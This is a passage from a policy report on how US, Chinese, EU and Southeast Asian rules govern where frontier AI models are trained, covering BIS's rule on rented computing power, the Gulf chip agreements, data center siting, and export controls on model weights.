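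Sites rented from separate landlords, each below the threshold, would not add up in the same way. A Chinese company would need about 39 such sites to buy 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. It could use them for many smaller jobs, such as running experiments, adapting models or generating training data, but it could not easily combine them into a single run, since sites that share one workload begin to resemble linked data centers. A later section covers whether a developer could train one large model across distant sites and whether anyone would notice.

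BIS's interpretation of its 2023 rule makes this strategy harder, because the test of whether a restricted-country company remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power applies to data centers of any size. A data center with 300 H100s, all rented to one company from Shenzhen, is far below 12,000,000 TPP and would still need a license. To avoid both controls, a site with 757 H100s for a Chinese tenant must have at least as many for other customers. Thirty-nine such sites would hold about 59,000 H100s, and the tenant would need to find landlords with enough other customers to use half of them.

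### Customers behind the customer

Section 744.24 covers access through an intermediary as well as direct access, according to National Law Review. For example, if a Singaporean firm rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka and sublets them to a company in Hangzhou, that capacity counts toward the threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may have to find out who their customers' customers are.

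The rule also covers cases in which the restricted company never uses the chips itself. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a license is necessary when a customer uses remote access to train models for restricted-country companies or to supply models to them. Without this provision, a Chinese developer could commission a model from a friendly contractor and receive the finished weights. Several firms' summaries use the words "supply" and "provide", which may also cover models that no Chinese company commissioned. For example, a Singaporean AI company that trained its own model in Osaka and sold it to Chinese businesses might use up the data center's allowance. Because the license requirement here applies to the chips, it does not settle whether a chatbot's answer is itself an export.

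A server manufacturer in Taiwan cannot see any of this from its own records. To show that it lacks knowledge of a forbidden use, an exporter should therefore obtain information about how the foreign data center checks its customers, and be able to give that information to BIS. The checks must cover whether persons located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the matter before shipping.

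The questions a seller must ask are broader than the test for a license, and law firms sometimes conflate the two. Jones Day describes the license requirement as covering companies located in D:5 countries or owned or controlled by persons there. The preamble uses a narrower test, under which the company or its ultimate parent must have its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. If a startup with its headquarters in Singapore has a Chinese fund among its shareholders, the seller has to find out about the fund, but the startup's rentals count toward the threshold only if its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, is actually in China. According to the preamble, the broader questions are meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". An exporter who learns of a Chinese controlling shareholder will probably want to know much more before concluding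 that no license is necessary.

These checks depend on contracts that many operators signed before the rule existed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that existing agreements to sell capacity may not give an operator the right to ask who owns a customer or how it uses the chips. Katten also warns the banks and investors that finance data centers, since losing a large tenant can threaten the repayment of a loan. For operators, the simplest solution with many Chinese customers will be to refuse them or keep them well below the threshold, though this may turn away some business that BIS would have licensed.

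### Chips already in place

The rule also covers changes of use after a sale. Otherwise, the Osaka operator could evade it by buying servers for Japanese customers and switching them to a Chinese one six months later. A change from a permitted to a forbidden use counts as an in-country transfer, which needs a license even if the servers never move. Whoever has the servers at that point must apply, even if it had no part in the original import. A seller that ships without a license must also tell the recipient that such a change needs BIS's permission and that the recipient must follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance.

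Building the chips into a foreign product does not exempt them from the rule. Morrison Foerster explains that a reexporter who knows of a forbidden data center use cannot rely on the EAR's usual allowance for foreign-made goods with a small share of American content.

Section 744.24(b)(3) gives a transition period to data centers that were already serving restricted-country companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is apparently not enough, because the text refers to obtaining the license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. For example, an operator may have signed a contract in October for capacity that it will deliver in January, or a long-standing customer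 may want more chips in December.

A more basic problem, according to WilmerHale, is that the rule does not identify which prohibition an operator would break by continuing to operate without a license. If the chips arrived lawfully before November 19 and their use has not changed since, the operator has not exported or transferred anything since the rule took effect. The stated penalty fits this reading, because it concerns the operator's future access to chips. Losing that access is a serious threat to a company that must buy new chips every few years to remain competitive, but a weaker one to an operator that plans to earn what it can from its current machines and then close.

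BIS does not require a license when a data center's computing power serves only a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale quotes the definition as a tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content to users. An online retailer's product suggestions and a social media app's feed would qualify, but a chatbot or an image generator would not, because it creates new content. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* directs companies to filing instructions for the exclusions and warns that these may change.

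This exemption protects a lot of ordinary business by Chinese companies abroad, but it also makes compliance hard to verify, because the chips that rank videos can often train a language model. The word "exclusively" prohibits mixed use on paper. In practice, BIS depends on the exporter's report and on the data center operator's willingness to notice what its tenant is running. The operator has little reason to look closely when the tenant pays well, even though the tenant's computing volume may be far above the threshold.

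### Whether BIS may regulate a rental

WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority under ECRA, because BIS now claims to regulate a service that foreign companies provide abroad. BIS's earlier positions weaken its case. For years it told companies that computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and its support for the Remote Access Security Act suggested that it thought new legislation was necessary. That is hard to reconcile with its current position that the 2023 rule already covered most large rentals.

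The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can answer that it is still regulating chips. Its preamble calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", and export law has long restricted goods based on how they will be used. If BIS may refuse to let a Japanese company buy chips on behalf of a Chinese laboratory, it seems a short step to refusing chips that the company will operate for that laboratory. An agency can also support a clarifying bill without conceding that it lacks the power. The argument is strongest for new shipments, where there is an actual export to license. It is weaker when BIS claims authority over a change of tenant on chips that have been in Osaka for a year, and weakest for services already running in November, where BIS has not said what the violation would be.

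Foreign operators may comply regardless of how courts would rule, since they need American chips and BIS decides whether they get them. The rule also puts pressure on their governments. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists possible consequences: import restrictions, new chip license requirements, a lower status in the US export control system, and Entity List designations or temporary export bans for the foreign persons involved. The department can therefore use tariffs or similar measures to penalize a country for not enforcing a restriction that may not exist in that country's law.

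BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work on the rule and written its text. Agencies do not usually announce that someone else wrote their regulations, and WilmerHale takes the statement as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue this one. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The authorship matters because BIS has to apply the rule, which means deciding license applications case by case, interpreting terms such as "linked data centers" and choosing which operators to investigate. If BIS disliked the rule, it could soften it considerably through these decisions, while Treasury and the National Security Council could press it to be strict.

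The rule is binding while BIS takes comments, so the companies most affected cannot wait for the final version. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027, four weeks before existing services need their licenses. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important subjects of comment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that President Trump has spoken of possible restrictions on American companies that operate data centers abroad, but the firm could not tell how his remarks might become policy. Such restrictions would conflict with the rest of the November rule, which lets American companies equip data centers in Malaysia and Brazil without a license.

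## Agreements with Gulf states and data center sites in the United States

The Trump administration has let some foreign buyers get AI chips by negotiating with their governments and approving specific companies. When the Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reported that Washington would negotiate each country's chip access through a bilateral agreement instead of imposing caps. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gained the most from this approach. It had cheap energy, land and large state investment funds but could not count on getting American chips.

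### The Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump visited the UAE that month, and the two governments signed the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. They also announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati AI company G42 would build, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about four and a half times that of the New Carlisle site. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), the campus includes Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data center for OpenAI, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank among the other partners. The partners intended to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

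The White House said that, as a condition of the partnership, the UAE would invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its rules for the country in July 2026, it announced that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to matching investments. The Diffusion Rule's home-share condition for cloud companies had a similar aim. Unlike that condition, which BIS could have enforced, the UAE's promise is diplomatic, and a shortfall would be a matter for negotiation.

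Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement could let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The licenses that followed covered far fewer chips. In November 2025 Microsoft said it had permission to ship the equivalent of 60,400 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, to the UAE as newer GB300s, in addition to the equivalent of 21,500 A100s licensed under President Biden. If Microsoft measures equivalence by total processing performance (TPP), the new permission covers only about 5,600 of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips.

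G42 received a larger allowance that month. The United States approved up to 35,000 GB300 systems or their equivalent for buyers in the UAE and the same number for Saudi Arabia, according to ServerNews' Russian-language article *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026). Even counting each GB300 as a single chip, 35,000 of them have about as much computing power as 119,000 H100s. At 40 percent of their rated speed, they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about four months. One of these licenses was therefore enough for a frontier-scale training run in the Gulf, although G42 would have had to devote every chip to it.

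### From licenses to a list of names

On July 10, 2026, BIS replaced individual licenses with a list of approved recipients. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives license-free access to AI chips to Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not to state-owned corporations or government contractors. It also approves G42 and its cloud division, Core42. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries are on the list: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips any of them may import. BIS expected the whole rule, which also covers military and satellite exports, to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year.

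The November 2026 rule kept this arrangement. American ownership alone does not qualify a company, although it does in Malaysia or Brazil. Anthropic, for example, is not on the list, so a shipment of chips to its own data center in Abu Dhabi would need a license, but BIS would presume approval. A company that wants to join the list can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

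G42 and Core42 have approval only until April 6, 2027. BIS says in the rule's preamble that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply again to keep their status. *Will G42 become a US company?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such language and did not know how the companies could satisfy it. Incorporating in Delaware might be enough, or BIS might expect G42 to sell a majority stake to Americans. The regulation itself does not mention becoming a US company. It provides that the approval expires on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so G42 may need BIS to act even if it restructures.

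Accounts of G42's plans conflict. In July, people familiar with the discussions told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Hindustan Times as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, that Emirati officials had indicated G42 would become a US company with mostly American investors. By November, G42 would say only that it already had substantial American ties and was assessing its options. June Park, a political economist interviewed by EnterpriseAM, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring. If the approval lapses, G42 can still apply for licenses under a presumption of approval, so it would mainly face delays unless the administration also changes its review policy.

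### Who may train there, and where the weights may stay

No published condition specifies who may train a frontier model in Abu Dhabi or forbids keeping frontier weights there. Neither subject appears in the July rule. When the governments announced the campus in 2025, they said its computing power was reserved for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers. That restricts who may sell the computing power but leaves largely open what customers may do with it. The 2025 licenses may have stricter terms, since BIS made them conditional on security and reporting requirements, but the government generally keeps license terms confidential.

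The clearest public limit is on customers from China and other restricted countries. BIS states in the July rule that approval does not override the end-use and end-user controls in part 744 of the EAR. The November control on rented computing power is in that part, so Microsoft or G42 would need a license to provide a Chinese developer with more than 12,000,000 TPP in Abu Dhabi. A French or Indian developer could rent the same capacity to train any model without triggering this control.

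The July rule requires every "end user" of a license-free shipment to be on the list, but other tenants probably do not need approval. The EAR define an end user as someone abroad who receives and ultimately uses the exported item, and a startup in Dubai that rents time on Core42's chips never receives them. BIS blurred this definition in November by calling a data center's main customer a "remote end user", but it was explaining its controls on companies from restricted countries.

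Model weights are probably already in the UAE. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using its chips there to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. If the models run on those chips, copies of their weights are in Emirati data centers. A ban on storing weights there would stop American companies from running their best models on the campus, which is a large part of what the UAE wants from it. The July rule contains no physical or cybersecurity standards to replace the security conditions in the Diffusion Rule's data center program.

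### Saudi Arabia and the American AI Exports Program

Saudi Arabia made similar deals but receives less favorable treatment under export law. Capacity Media reported that within hours of the Commerce Department's announcement in May 2025, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to supply high-end chips to the kingdom. The main buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, which received the Saudi allowance of up to 35,000 GB300s that November. Humain also announced plans with xAI for a 500-megawatt data center in the kingdom. The UAE's list has no Saudi counterpart, so Humain's suppliers need licenses under a presumption of approval. As with G42's license, the public does not know whether the terms restrict training or the storage of weights.

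President Trump turned this kind of deal into a general policy in July 2025 with an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. The order told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data centers, cloud services, models, security measures and applications. Each group names the countries it wants to sell to and explains who will own and operate the data centers. The government can support chosen packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. Participants must still comply with export controls, so chips in a package for Indonesia would still need a license.

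Under the program, the United States treats the location of AI computing as something it can sell. Officials help American companies build computing power in other countries instead of capping how much those countries can have, and they hope to gain influence as the countries come to depend on the equipment.

### The dispute over building in the Gulf

Supporters of these agreements argue that countries will build AI data centers in any case, and that the United States should want them to use American technology. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing that the Diffusion Rule had signaled to 120 nations that they "couldn’t necessarily count on us", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Supporters' best example is G42, which broke with Chinese partners while seeking American chips, according to ServerNews. Its campus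 will run largely on American software and depend on American suppliers for maintenance and replacements.

The strength of the supporters' argument depends on whether China could have supplied the same computing power. Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year and would deliver most of them within China. So the UAE could not have equipped a five-gigawatt campus with Chinese chips in 2025, and it had much more to lose from a break with Washington than supporters imply. The argument is stronger for smaller countries whose needs Huawei could meet, and it will become stronger for the Gulf if Chinese production rises.

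Critics fear that China will obtain the chips or rent access to them. The size of the Abu Dhabi site reduces this risk slightly, because a few large operators with named American partners are easier to inspect than hundreds of resellers. BIS also has an export control officer in the country. But BIS calls the UAE a global logistics hub, with dense transport connections that smugglers could exploit. License-free access removes the check on each shipment, so officials rely more on records, inspections and the operators' honesty.

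A thief can steal model weights without moving any hardware, because anyone with sufficient access to the machines could copy the file. A foreign government also has legal and physical power over buildings on its territory. American operators can limit the risk with encryption, their own staff and strict access controls. The public cannot tell whether American officials have required any of these measures. Operators face foreign spies at home as well, but the United States has less ability to police a site in Abu Dhabi than one in Ohio.

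War is a more immediate danger to data centers in the Gulf. Two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE were hit in March 2026, during the Iran war. In September Amazon said it could not restore resources and data that customers had kept only in one of its zones there, according to EnterpriseAM. A developer can protect its weights by keeping copies elsewhere, but a long training run would stop if the building went offline. A company planning to train in the Gulf would have to keep spare capacity in another country or accept the delay.

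Critics also worry that the United States gives up leverage once the chips arrive. It keeps some leverage because AI chips age quickly and G42's approval expires in April, so Washington can refuse to approve the next generation. But the administration may hesitate to cut off the chips because it needs Emirati bases and investment. After the war with Iran began, Emirati officials went directly to the White House to ask for better treatment, and the July upgrade rewarded the UAE for fighting alongside the United States.

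Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, he and others agreed to invest $500 million for a 49 percent stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Democrats call this a major conflict of interest and the White House denies any conflict, according to the Hindustan Times. There is no public proof that the investment bought the chip approvals, and the war is another possible explanation for the July rule. But the deal gives critics a reason to doubt that officials would enforce the conditions against G42 as strictly as against a company without such ties.

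### Building in the United States

Some Gulf money is going into American sites. Core42 secured $550 million from HSBC in June 2026. It is expanding its site at Lake Mariner in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. Its suppliers need no export license for chips at these sites, but Core42 needs electricity and permission to build, as any American company would.

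In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to each find at least three sites on federal land to speed up construction of "frontier AI data centers", defined as those able to produce models near or beyond the state of the art. Private developers would lease the land, pay for construction and add enough clean power to cover the sites' needs. The data centers were to reach full capacity by the end of 2027. This was the most explicit federal plan for locating frontier training inside the United States, but it relied on offering land and did not prevent developers from building elsewhere.

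President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI data centers in July 2025 and issued his own. The new order covers projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, including large training sites, and offers help to those with at least $500 million in committed investment. It directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews, speed up permits and make federal land available, and it drops Biden's clean power conditions. The Energy Department picked four of its own sites for data centers that month: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

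Federal orders have limited reach because most data centers stand on private land. Local governments decide whether a developer may build there, and state agencies issue most air pollution permits, which a company needs to run its own gas turbines. States also regulate much of the electricity system. A one-gigawatt site uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, and the local utility may have to build transmission lines and find new generation before connecting it. This can take years, while a developer can buy and install chips in months.

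Texas law can affect a training run. In 2025 the state passed Senate Bill 6, which sets rules for new electricity customers that need 75 megawatts or more. They must pay for studies of their grid connection and disclose whether they are seeking power for the same project elsewhere, because developers often apply in several places, which distorts forecasts of demand. The grid operator can also have large new customers cut off during an emergency, before it has to black out homes. An AI developer can save its progress and resume a training run later, so it may tolerate these interruptions better than a company that serves customers around the clock.

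Electricity and permits largely determine where a company trains within the United States, and export law has almost no direct effect there. Export law does determine which other countries can compete for the site. The UAE had land and energy long before 2025 but could not plan a five-gigawatt campus around Nvidia chips until the US government agreed to allow their export. American developers can now choose between Texas and Abu Dhabi, and a slow grid connection at home makes the Gulf more attractive. A governor or county board could therefore push a frontier training run overseas by delaying power or permits, without dealing with BIS.

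## Rules of China, the European Union and Southeast Asian states

A developer that trains a model outside the United States may also have to satisfy other governments. China restricts what its AI companies can take abroad. The European Union (EU) regulates models that companies supply there, even if all the training took place outside Europe. Malaysia and Singapore are hubs for the chips that the US government worries about, and both have had to decide how far to help enforce American rules.

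### China's technology export catalogue

China regulates technology exports through a catalogue first published in 2001. Companies may not export technologies on the prohibited list and need a license for those on the restricted list, as Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* explains. They can freely export everything else but must register the contracts, according to Global Times' *China updates tech export control catalogue*. Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American assets.

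On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, counts six AI technologies that companies could not export and 17 that would need a license. A large model's core technology includes its weights, source code, architecture and methods for making training more efficient. It would need a license if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if the model had at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the world's leading models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the ranking test as a top-ten place on relevant leaderboards.

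The draft could also cover a model because of its training data. Companies could not export models trained on what Chinese law calls core data, and they would need a license to export models trained on "important data", a broad category of information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Both rules would apply even if the data never left China. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the 2-trillion test applies only to models trained on important data. The law firm treats size and data as separate grounds for control, which would cover more models.

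China's draft export rules would not treat foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface as an export, according to dpa-AFX's *China Proposes Export Controls On 23 AI Technologies* (2026). Installing a covered model on a server abroad would be an export, though a Chinese company that owns the server could qualify for an automatic license. American law, by contrast, leaves open whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

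The draft could also affect training runs abroad. A Beijing developer that rents chips in Johor may send its source code and training methods there, and both count as core technology under the draft if the model crosses a threshold. The ministries propose automatic licenses for some cross-border research, but it is unclear whether a commercial rental would qualify.

The ministries took comments on the draft until November 15, and the new lists are not yet in force. Since October 16, a temporary rule has required companies to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad (including model weights), or let a foreign party take control of the technology's owner. The rule also covers deals that were already under way.

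Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so strict limits would affect users worldwide. In July the Commerce Ministry discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai restricting overseas access to both closed and open-weight models, according to a Reuters report relayed in Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. The October draft is milder because it excludes technology that is already public and offers automatic licenses for open-source exports. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July speech, and concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them. Delay limits its options because, as Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out, withdrawing a model after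 release has no practical effect when copies remain online.

### Foreign chips and companies that leave

China also limits which chips its companies can train on at home. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the government had told new state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Together with the import approvals that have held up the H200, this policy gives Chinese developers a reason to train abroad, and it may be pushing training runs toward foreign data centers that the US is trying to stop them from using.

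Beijing is less willing to let AI companies leave China. Butterfly Effect, the startup behind the AI agent Manus, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan before it became a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it that December. Chinese regulators began investigating in January 2026 and in March reportedly barred two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. On April 27 the state planning agency ordered the parties to cancel the purchase. Meta told CNN that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (Liu, 2026, *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus*). In August Manus announced it would operate independently again and delete some users' data from the period since the acquisition.

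Manus sells a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web, and the case did not concern a training run. But it showed AI developers that moving its headquarters does not put a company out of China's reach while its founders can still be kept in the country. According to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, a person briefed on the decision thought its main purpose was to deter similar deals. Under the American headquarters test, a startup that really moves to Singapore with its parent company may no longer be a restricted-country company, even though Beijing still treats it as Chinese.

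Beijing can now learn of such moves earlier. The October registration duty applies when control of listed technology passes to a foreign party. Since December 1, Chinese firms have also had to report outbound investments at least 10 working days in advance so officials can review them for national security risks, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

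### Beijing's answer to the November rule

The day after BIS issued its rule on rented computing power, China's Commerce Ministry said it would take countermeasures "if the US persists" (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). Its actions over the next two weeks were mixed. On November 24 the ministry extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need these minerals, and China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), so the ban would have been a powerful form of retaliation.

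The extension lasts until January 27, 2027, shortly after the wider trade truce is due to expire. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), stresses that China's general licensing requirements and its ban on exports for US military use remain in place. Beijing can therefore still use the threat of export restrictions in the next round of talks. On November 30 it introduced worldwide export controls on some advanced robots, citing national security. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* does not link the robot controls to the chip rule.

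### How the EU AI Act applies to models trained elsewhere

Whether the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to a model depends on where a company supplies it, not where the company trained it. Article 2 covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, as large language models do. Supplying one for free in the course of business counts, so an open-weight release can fall under the Act. Article 2 also excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. A company could train a model in Finland, sell it only in Asia and have none of the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

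The duties increase with the size of the training run. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is "presumed to have high impact capabilities", which places it in the category of models with systemic risk. This threshold is a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate of the operations used to train Grok 4 and a tenth of the threshold in China's draft. A data center at the American limit of 12,000,000 TPP, running at 40 percent of its rated speed, would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations.

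The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, although it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Article 55 requires it to evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior, to reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents. The provider must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model "and the physical infrastructure of the model". This last duty can affect a data center in Texas or Johor and is the closest the Act comes to regulating a training site abroad.

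Copyright duties apply to smaller general-purpose models too. EU law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owners have reserved their rights, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. Article 53 requires every provider to have "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright" and to respect these reservations. According to Recital 106, these duties apply "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training take place. This is meant to keep providers from gaining an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's own.

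The reach of this duty is uncertain. Copyright law is territorial, so American law normally governs copying in Virginia. A provider could argue that such copying does not breach EU copyright law and that its policy need not cover it. The recital is the Commission's best reply, but recitals only guide how a law is interpreted and are not binding by themselves. A cautious developer will respect European rights reservations when collecting data, because it cannot easily remove a work's influence from trained weights.

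From August 2, 2026, the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but cannot stop a training run.

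### Singapore and Malaysia

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 17 that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use Singapore to circumvent them, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Its prosecutors rely on domestic law, and in February 2025 they charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. Singapore is also investigating whether Megaspeed, a local cloud company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, made false declarations. Prosecutors in such cases must prove deception but not a breach of US export rules, so a data center that openly rented chips to a Chinese developer would not have committed this kind of fraud.

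Most of the chips Singapore's companies buy never arrive in the country, so its customs officers cannot inspect them. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's chip revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 figures. Wong offered to help the US check the chips that are in Singapore, and American officials had already carried out one check, at Megaspeed, in June 2025. The US has apparently been less cooperative. Singapore's home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigation despite repeated requests, according to HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules*.

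Malaysia has promised to follow the American rules more directly. Its trade ministry said that the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", according to Global News, and it is investigating whether companies reexported chips from Malaysia. Second Finance Minister Amir Hamzah Azizan said on November 25, "We will comply". The government has also pledged to tell data center operators not to host or serve firms that Washington has blacklisted. In practice, this would extend the American blacklist to data centers in Malaysia, even those that need no new American chips.

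Malaysia has a lot to lose from the curbs because data center and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in the worst case it considered, the curbs would lower economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That scenario assumes six months of disruption to data centers and delays to a quarter of ongoing construction. The loss would still be modest for an economy that grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter.

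The burden will fall unevenly because American-owned data centers need no license. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects months of delay for new projects by companies with Chinese links. He told CNA in *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that telecom companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own chips would also suffer. Both governments therefore want their own companies to be able to compete with Microsoft and Amazon at home, in addition to permission to import chips.

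### Controlling inputs, location or the market

Governments influence training runs in three main ways, which differ in when they take effect and what a developer must give up to avoid them.

| What the government controls | Examples | When it takes effect | How a developer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | American chip licenses; China's chip rules for state-funded data centers | Before the run | Find chips or funding outside the controls |
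| Location | The US-UAE agreement; Malaysia's instructions to data centers | Before or during the run | Train in another country |
| The product's market | The EU AI Act | Mostly when the developer releases the model | Stay out of that market |

Of the controls described here, only those on inputs can prevent a training run in a country whose government wants it to go ahead. They require a near-monopoly on something the developer needs, and they weaken as rival suppliers improve. The United States has a near-monopoly in advanced chips, but Malaysia and the EU do not. China's catalogue acts partly as an input control, when a developer in Beijing needs to send code abroad for training, and partly as a control on the finished weights.

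A host government can enforce conditions on a site more easily than BIS can from Washington, but it competes with other hosts for investment, and a developer can often move to a more lenient one.

A government can set rules for models offered in its market without controlling the chips or territory used to train them. The EU, for example, can set standards for a training run in Texas without knowing which building it used. Such rules do little about models trained for an army or for customers elsewhere. They suit a government that wants commercial developers to train carefully, but not one that wants to keep a rival from having the model at all.

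### Where duties collide for one company

A company can comply with many of these rules at once. For the same model, it can obtain an American chip license, register a technology transfer in China and follow European copyright policy, if it can pay for the lawyers and accept the delay. The rules conflict when one government requires an action that another punishes.

A Singaporean cloud operator with a data center in Johor, a sales office in Shanghai and a large Chinese customer could face conflicting American and Chinese rules by February 17, 2027. If it cannot get an American license by then, it must reduce the customer's computing power or risk losing access to future chips. On November 30 the US government warned companies that China could penalize them for complying with American export controls and might prevent their executives from leaving the country. Global Times' *China rejects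 US business risk warning, citing double standards* reports that the warning cited six Chinese decrees issued since April, which govern the conduct of companies with operations in China, inside and outside the country. China's Commerce Ministry replied that companies acting lawfully have no reason for concern, but that does not help the operator if Chinese law treats restricting the customer's access as an offense. The operator could close its Shanghai office, but it would lose a good way to find Chinese customers for the capacity it may still lawfully rent.

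A Chinese developer selling a very large model in Europe could face conflicting EU and Chinese laws. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request access to a model for evaluation, including its source code, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. If China adopts its draft, sending that source code to Brussels would probably require a license as an export of core technology. If Beijing denied the license, the developer would have to break one law or the other, or persuade the Commission to evaluate the model through an interface that leaves the code in China.

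## Export controls on model weights

Weights fit export law better than anything else about a trained model because they are a file. At 8 bits per weight, a model with 2 trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes. An ordinary one-gigabit connection could send it abroad in under five hours, and a courier could carry it on one hard disk. Either transfer counts as an export under the EAR. The recipient still needs the model's architecture and some supporting code, but developers often publish these, and a skilled team can reconstruct them more easily than it can train new weights.

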